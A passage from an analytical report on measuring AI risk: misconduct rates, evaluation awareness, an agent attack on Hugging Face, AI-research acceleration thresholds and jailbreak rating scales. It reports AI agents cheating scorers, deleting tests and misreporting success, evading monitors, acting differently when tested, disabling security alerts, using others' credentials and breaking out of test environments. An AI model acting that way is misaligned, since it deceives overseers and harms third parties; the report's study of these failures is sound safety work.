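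To say which model misbehaves more overall, one would have to know how people use them. Suppose that 1% of uses resemble AISI's test and the rest resemble OpenAI's. Astra's overall rate would be

0.01 × 29.2% + 0.99 × 0.063% = 0.35%

and Sol's would be 0.20%. If only 0.1% of uses resembled AISI's test, Astra's rate would be 0.09% and Sol's 0.14%, so the order would reverse. The two models would be level when about 0.3% of uses were of AISI's kind. This treats a complete attack and a serious flag as equally bad, which they are probably not, and it ignores the filters that would normally block some attacks. But it shows that a difference of less than one percentage point in the mix of tasks can decide which model looks safer.

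Published rates for other kinds of misconduct vary just as widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert. Both rates are about 30 times Astra's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulation, but the models, users and definitions of "serious" all differ.

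The same model can also get very different scores for what sounds like the same fault. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but on Goodhart Labs' unfinished test of cheating, it cheated about 30% of the time. Either figure alone could mislead a reader about how often the model cheats.

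### Models that recognise tests

A rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may change its behaviour.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described some early evidence in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Apollo and OpenAI removed passages of a model's written reasoning that mentioned it might be in a test, the model acted covertly more often. Hobbhahn also saw more signs of awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), and thought they came mostly from the stage of training meant to make it behave well. In an earlier experimental model, the awareness seemed to come from training for capability. If he is right, developers cannot avoid the problem by changing only one stage of training.

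Models have since become more aware of being tested. Anthropic now checks its models' internal workings for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice. It found such signs in 32% of its audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

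Cheema objects that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 was aware but not whether the awareness made it behave better or worse, or by how much. A simple formula shows why that matters:

Measured rate = a × w + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of tests the model recognises, w is its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test, and u is the rate when it does not. Suppose w is 1%, u is 10%, and the model recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate of misconduct is then 2.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, its rate in real use is 9.1%, more than three times as high. Anthropic's 43% is roughly a value for a, but nobody can use it to correct the result without also knowing w and u.

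In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often agents respected warnings they came across during a task, in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, although most people would expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

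This is probably because models often misidentified the test's purpose. Some mistook the warning for a malicious instruction planted in the material and assumed the testers wanted them to ignore it.

| What the model thought the test measured | Share of attempts that respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions (incorrect) | 22.8% |
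| All attempts | 46.1% |

These figures alone could mean only that better-behaved models are also better at guessing a task's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose and telling them a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample, but the experiment is fairly strong evidence that a model's guess about the purpose affects its behavior.

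A quick experiment on an Anthropic model had a different result. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice (2026) called the findings very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, and they come from one task. They may also be compatible with OpenAI's findings, because the added line identified the task as a test of the model's behaviour, which was a strong hint that it should not cheat.

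Developers therefore can't correct every score by the same amount, or even in the same direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accepts that awareness may lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misconduct. It adds that models with better scores on the warning test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some use for ranking models even though its rates were wrong.

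### Measuring closer to real use

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' replies. This gives testers a realistic mix of situations, which neither AISI's scenarios nor most benchmarks provide. But the imitated replies can contain inconsistencies, and models are getting better at noticing them, so a simulation that seems real to current models may be obviously artificial to later ones.

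Outsiders do not have OpenAI's records. They could use public collections of conversations such as WildChat, but OpenAI warns that older conversations may not bring out the same failures or failure rates, because people now use AI so differently.

A developer can also monitor its models in live use, where they meet situations that no tester had to invent. For example, OpenAI found one agent that had switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, apparently because it took the alerts to be messages. But a monitor can miss misconduct, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. The developer also gets this evidence only once the model is in use, even if only inside the company.

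### What a test without failures can show

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test. As with a model that never completes The Last Ones, a clean record still leaves room for a rate above zero. For n independent runs, the highest rate r that would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution to:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r is approximately 3/n, so for 1,000 runs it is about 0.3%. Zero bad acts in 1,000 test runs is therefore consistent with about 3,000 bad acts in a million uses.

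| Test runs, all without a bad act | Highest rate consistent with the result | Bad acts in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. Running more tests is not always practical. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, and at that price three million runs would cost about $500 million. Short tasks are much cheaper, but they give a model fewer opportunities to go wrong.

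Even the 0.3% is often too optimistic. If the monitor catches only half of all bad acts, a clean record in 1,000 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. The variety of situations matters more. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 100 times, and each scenario either always provokes the bad act or never does. The tester then has only ten observations, and a clean record is consistent with up to about 26% of scenarios provoking the bad act.

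A rate of 0.3% might be tolerable for a minor fault, such as an overconfident summary, but not for an act that could kill thousands of people. No practical number of ordinary test runs could show that the rate of such an act is low enough, so a developer would have to rely on safeguards that limit the damage when it occurs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a capability test. A good score on that test would have shown that the agents were skilled enough to carry out such an attack, but not how likely they were to do it.

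GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% cheating rate on AISI's cyber tests would have been more informative, but AISI published it about a week after the attack, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If OpenAI had known this rate beforehand, it would have had good reason to expect agents to leave the permitted area. The rate would not have shown how far they would go, because it counts a small shortcut and a break-in at another company as one case each.

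It also describes agents working separately, whereas the agents at OpenAI worked together. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If each agent had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting such an attack by itself, the chance that at least one of 1,200 would start it would be about 70%, and if others then followed, hundreds would take part. A test of 1,000 separate agents with the same propensity would find no bad act 37% of the time.

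METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. AISI similarly explained that in its own incident later that month, the agents' basic reason for going out of bounds was to complete the task. A test for hostility or a desire for power could easily have missed both incidents. The motive makes no difference to the company whose systems are attacked, but knowing it helps predict where the behaviour will recur. Agents that break rules to get a better score are most likely to do so where the task is hard, only the score counts, and a forbidden method is available.

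OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes other failures that the company's existing tests had missed, which occurred during internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. One of its tests for the later GPT-6.2 models checks whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

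Such tests can show whether a known failure has become rarer, but AISI considers finding new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem. OpenAI now looks for them with auditor agents, which use a lot of computing power to vary a task and its surroundings until the model misbehaves. The auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because an auditor keeps changing the task until something goes wrong, its findings prove that a failure is possible but don't provide a rate for r in the formula for expected harm.

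## A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research. This ability harms nobody in itself, but faster research would bring other dangers forward and leave less time to prepare for them. Suppose software companies need a year to repair the flaws that each new generation of models can find. They can keep up if a new generation arrives every two years, but if one arrives every five months, they fall further behind each time.

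Anterola and colleagues add that new models might become harder to understand, which would increase the risk of losing control of them. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), making years of progress in months could also weaken the checks on power within and between states and companies. Anthropic is also concerned about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons. For now it tests only for AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models best.

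The formula for expected harm is of little use here, because automated research has no attackers and no particular victim. The damage would come through cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the formula's inputs. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure how fast AI is improving. Their result can't be converted into deaths or dollars, so nobody can compare it with a limit on risk.

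### What the three developers have written

The table paraphrases the same versions of the three policies as the earlier comparison of misuse thresholds.

| Developer | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first condition | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five) | Its human researchers |
| Anthropic, second condition | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI does the research | Progress without much help from AI |
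| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has made AI progress accelerate substantially | "Historical rates" |

Either condition is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. It says a step of that size would take four weeks at the Critical level, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

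In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, which together amount to a ninefold increase in scale. Fitting two such years into one would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If better tools doubled only the rate of algorithmic progress, the increase would be 27-fold (3 × 9), and overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast as normal. With the growth in computing power unchanged, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and nine times as fast to multiply it by five.

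Anthropic's threshold has since become harder to cross. The April version compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. The July version also requires progress to be double the fastest rate the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The change guards against mistaking an ordinary burst of progress for automation, but it came soon after an unusually large improvement in Anthropic's models.

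Anthropic recommends that developers who cross this threshold have safeguards against their own staff, strong enough that even the chief executive could not get around the rules on internal use. Anthropic's own commitments are more modest, and include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems.

### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared threshold. A model would cross it by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend rate produce 15 months of normal progress, which puts the company 12 months ahead of trend. Anthropic's doubling would give the same lead after a year.

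| Speed compared with trend | Duration | Normal progress achieved | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 24 months | 72 months | 48 months |

The equivalence holds only if OpenAI's "several months" means three and progress in 2024 was no faster than the average for 2018 to 2024. If "several" meant six, OpenAI's threshold would require a lead of 24 months.

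Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold speed because all three companies should be able to accept it. Reaching that speed takes more advanced models, so the threshold is less demanding for developers. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible because it does not specify how much acceleration is "substantial". However, the shared threshold has a serious gap. As the last row of the table shows, a company that progressed at three times the normal speed for two years would end up four years ahead of the trend without crossing it.

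The test itself has three steps:

1. Quantify progress. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They considered METR's time horizon, but it is too close to its ceiling.
2. Fix a baseline. They fit a straight line to a company's past scores, using either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The slope of the line, r₀, is the normal rate of progress.
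3. Look for a break. They compare the company's newest leading model with an earlier one released at least three months before it.

The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this puts models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests.

The baseline period has to stay fixed. Suppose each generation of models arrives 25% faster than the last. A company that compared each generation only with the one before would always get a ratio of 1.25, even though the ninth generation would arrive about six times as fast as the first.

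For the third step, let C be a model's score and t its release date, and let k be the number of models the comparison goes back:

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

The company has crossed the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5 and the two models came out at least three months apart.

### The test applied to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier, so Anterola and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. The score rose 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. They based the normal rate on the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.

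43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66

Mythos Preview therefore did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175. Even so, Anthropic had made nearly a year of normal progress in less than four and a half months. The ratio rises to 3.29 if Opus 4.6 is the starting point, but that comparison covers only 61 days.

The inputs are rough because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off Anthropic's published document and took the baseline from two models instead of fitting a line to all of them. Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's because Anthropic uses its own selection of benchmarks. Even if each of the four scores were wrong by one point, the ratio would still lie between about 2.1 and 3.4, so reading errors are unlikely to change the verdict.

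### Late signals and other causes

The signal arrives late because the improvement in Mythos Preview came from work that Anthropic did before it had the finished model. The test therefore could not measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up its successor. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that every company should be willing to accept a threshold that reacts so late. That is a fair defence of the threshold as a minimum, but the delay makes it a poor alarm. If a company progressed at five times the normal speed and then took two months to confirm the result and decide what to do, it would make another ten months' worth of normal progress in the meantime.

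A company could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. At the baseline used for Mythos Preview, a rise of 21 points in 91 days gives a ratio of 5.1. Releasing the same model a week later would reduce the ratio to 4.8. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date the model became available inside the company, but that date is often secret, and outside auditors might have to determine it.

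Another problem is that models eventually reach the maximum score on benchmarks. Epoch AI can add harder tests to the index, and Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope does not depend much on which tests the index includes, though they accept that each addition needs a new check. Better supporting software or more computing power during a test can also raise a model's score. If newer models benefit more from these, progress may look faster than it would under equal conditions.

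Showing that the model caused the acceleration is the hardest part. The formula contains only scores and dates, so a company that doubled its computing power or hired many more researchers could get the same result. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have risen just as sharply, and whether the company has used much more computing power. They also argue that faster progress calls for more safeguards whatever its cause, because society has less time to adapt. This is their best answer, but it turns the proposal into something the companies have not accepted, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both require AI to be the cause.

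### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic has since begun publishing an index of how much of its research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

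Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was a collaborator or leader (AL3 or above) on more than 90% of the work, and reached AL5 on none of it. Nearly all the growth in AI-led work came after March, when the share was 1%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures.

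The share of research work that Claude does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To make research five times as fast, Claude would have to do 80% of the work instantly. Claude's share could also rise without any of the old work going faster. If people still did 100 tasks and Claude led 35 small new ones, it would lead 26% of all tasks.

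Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work differ widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's effective output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. Even if Kwa is right, doubling research output may not double the rate at which the models' capabilities improve, which is what Anthropic's doubling test concerns.

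OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little high-level planning.

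The intern was a goal OpenAI had set for itself, separate from the thresholds in its safety framework. The company cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures on agents and code. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, for example, but they also had much more computing power. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, at about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

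OpenAI's figures also suggest that restricting one model may do little to slow research. When the company tightened the rules for its Astra model in August, the computing power for training models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

### Whether faster research feeds itself

Faster research is much more dangerous if each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose the first generation of models takes 20 weeks to develop, and each generation lets researchers work 25% faster on the next. The second generation then takes 16 weeks and the ninth less than four. But suppose each generation also requires 25% more research than the last, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Then every generation still takes 20 weeks.

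Researchers disagree about which case is more realistic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Eth and Davidson, who explore how progress in software alone could keep accelerating, and Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research would probably not accelerate progress by itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. That is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's 26% as evidence of acceleration.

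The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies two bottlenecks that tests of research skill leave out. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and they wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. The report also describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated that, if AI systems came to outperform people on month-long research projects, there would be an 18% chance that six years of progress would soon take only two. The last row of the table of leads shows progress at that speed, so even this scenario would not cross the shared threshold.

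*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that extreme acceleration of AI research may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Most of the relevant evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

### Outside checks

Outsiders have examined this threshold less than the ones for misuse. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that several outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI's framework uses the term "superhuman research-scientist" without giving a clear criterion for it. METR later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks, but the model cheated so much that METR did not consider the results robust.

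METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey Anthropic used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey of 16 employees because the model had done too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to be useful. On the most important question, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered anything below 50%. If an employee thought there was a 45% chance that the model could soon do the job, their answer would therefore have counted as evidence that it could not.

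Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but pointed out that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based that judgement largely on its own tests and on months of public use without signs of such automation. It recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which could give earlier warning than a survey.

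Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it let METR publish without redactions. METR wants later agreements to let the company redact sensitive information but not block a review.

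## Hazard scales and the attempts to make one official

Tests for different dangers give results in different units. AISI counts complete attacks on a simulated network, while Anterola and colleagues estimate the dollar cost of crime and set their threshold for automated research as a multiple of past progress. A government that wanted to tie safeguards to all these results would find a short list of levels easier to use. People who handle pathogens, nuclear material and software flaws have used such scales for years.

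### How three existing scales work

American laboratories follow biosafety levels from 1 to 4, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for agents that often kill and may have no vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola virus. Each level is a set of safeguards, ranging from handwashing and ordinary benches at level 1 to sealed rooms at level 4. To choose a level, staff consider how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether it can be treated, and what work they plan to do with the microbe. Growing a large batch of a virus may need more protection than testing a blood sample that contains it.

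Choosing a biosafety level is a judgement, but it draws on a lot of experience. In 1976, eight years before the first edition of the American guidelines, the microbiologist Robert Pike analysed 3,921 infections that people had caught through laboratory work. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, including ASL-3, on the biosafety scale.

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, of which category 1 is the most dangerous. An accident in a category 1 facility could seriously affect people outside the site. In category 2 the serious effects would stay within the site, and in category 3 they would stay close to the accident. The category depends mainly on how much radioactive material the facility holds. Each material has a threshold quantity, which the department works out from the radiation dose that a release could cause. If Q is the quantity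 of a material and T is its threshold, a facility reaches the category when:

Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1

A facility with 60% of the threshold for one material and 50% of the threshold for another reaches the category, because the fractions add up to 1.1. Adding them makes sense because every threshold represents the same dose. Assessors set the category as if filters and similar defences did nothing, and consider those defences only afterwards, so an operator can't get a milder category by installing better ones.

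The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and whether it exposes confidential data. The answers produce one value for the flaw's impact and another for how easy it is to exploit. In the simplest case, the score is the sum of the two, rounded up, but a flaw with no impact always scores 0. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine scores 5.9 + 3.9 = 9.8. If the attacker had to touch the machine, the flaw would score 5.9 + 0.9 = 6.8.

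Experts chose the weights in this formula, and version 4.0 replaced it with expert rankings of whole groups of flaws. Both versions rate how bad a flaw is, not how likely criminals are to use it. A separate system, EPSS, uses records of past attacks to estimate the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

### What AI lacks

A scale can work without a complete scientific basis. Biosafety levels aren't based on a measured quantity, and the CVSS weights are expert opinion. But the people who built these scales had at least one of three things that AI is short of: a stable object to rate, a quantity to measure, or a long record of incidents.

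A model is less stable than a bacterium or a flaw in one version of a program. A developer can improve it without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and its abilities depend on its tools and token budget. A scale could partly address this by assigning a level to a specific combination of model version, tools and token budget, and requiring a new assessment whenever one of them changes. Nobody could enforce the reassessment requirement for downloadable models, because users can retrain their own copies.

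The nearest equivalent to grams of plutonium is a test score, but assessors can't convert scores into harm as confidently. Doubling the plutonium could roughly double the dose, but a model that completes 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that completes 11, because an attacker needs all 32 to control the whole network.

The incident record has barely begun. On 16 October 2026, the American government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices define both a near-miss and an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence), in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An action counts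 as instructed if an outsider tricks the agent into it, so a record based on these definitions would leave out much of the misuse that the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons address.

Even a full record would go out of date quickly. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rated o1 a medium risk for both about seven months later. Biologists can still learn about a bacterium from a laboratory infection in the 1950s, but an incident with a two-year-old AI model may reveal little about its successor.

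### The draft scale for jailbreaks

AI's closest equivalent to CVSS is a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published version 1.0 of this scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. It covers only cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

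An assessor scores four components from 0 to 3. The table gives the two ends of each.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing models or tools offer | The model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
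| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. Adding the scores gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also limits how low or high the rating can be. The upper limit matters for a jailbreak that everybody can find and use but that gives attackers no new capability because a free tool does the same job.

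0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score without such a limit. It is a weighted sum:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of companies whose models the jailbreak works on, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects it can adapt to, and F is the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. None of the four terms depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere, so a jailbreak that worked on every model and subject could score 10 even if its output was available in a public library.

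Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026, with levels from 0 to 4. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and had modelled it explicitly on CVSS. Anthropic also adds up scores on four components, and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding scores on such a scale amounts to multiplying harm. If each point stands for three times as much harm, two points for one component and one for another make 9 × 3 = 27 times as much. But zero points would multiply the harm by 1, when a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should multiply it by 0. A sum therefore needs a separate rule for zero gain, and under Anthropic's draft, scoring stops in that case. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the rules leave something out, but may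 not lower it.

### One jailbreak at three dates

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that restores a model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks across several unrelated kinds of task. Finding it took an expensive search, and only a specialist can make it work. Three months later, someone publishes it. Three months after that, another company releases a free model that does the same things for anyone who asks.

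| | Only the researcher knows it | It is public | A free model does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The scores add up to 6 at both the first and last dates, but the ratings would differ greatly. At the last date, capability gain is zero, which caps the rating at the lowest level regardless of the other scores.

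The same thing can happen without a new model. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

A moving baseline helps a security team decide which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that gives attackers nothing new would waste time, but it is a poor way to measure how dangerous AI has become. In the invented case, the rating is lowest at the last date, when nobody needs a jailbreak and the public is in most danger. The Forum's members also release many of the models that move the baseline. They could publish a second rating against a fixed year, which would show whether a low score reflects good safeguards or a more dangerous market.

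The scale for capability gain has another weakness, at least as Tom's Hardware describes it. A score of 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with tools available elsewhere, while a score of 3 is based on comparing it with the same model without safeguards. A weak model that loses all its safeguards but is still no better than free tools fits both descriptions. The ceiling suggests that 0 is the right score, but the final version should make this explicit.

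### The proposal for official hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy outline from November 2026, proposed that the government rate the models themselves. The copy on the Washington Sun's website lists no sponsor or bill number, so it is unclear whether any member of Congress supports it.

Under the outline, NIST would set AI hazard levels with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan to implement them. The levels are modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels.

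Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models to check whether the safeguards match each model's risk. This would remove one weakness of the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI, who had to negotiate their access with the company they examine.

The outline leaves the hardest questions open: how many levels there would be, which tests would separate them, and whether a model would have one level or a separate level for each danger. The agencies could use the companies' existing thresholds to meet the deadline, but that would make phrases such as "significantly help" official while they are still hard to test.

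Six months is also very little time to build something better. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy alone, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. The levels can be checked against real incidents for cyberattacks and loss of control, since several occurred in the summer of 2026, but there have been no incidents involving biological weapons made with a model's help.

### Who would define the danger, and who would measure it

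Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that would give NIST a similar role. MeriTalk reports that NIST would write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and agents that escape from secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify the safeguards before release. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the framework as six principles to guide later laws and executive action.

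The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding substantive obligations in these areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would keep stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

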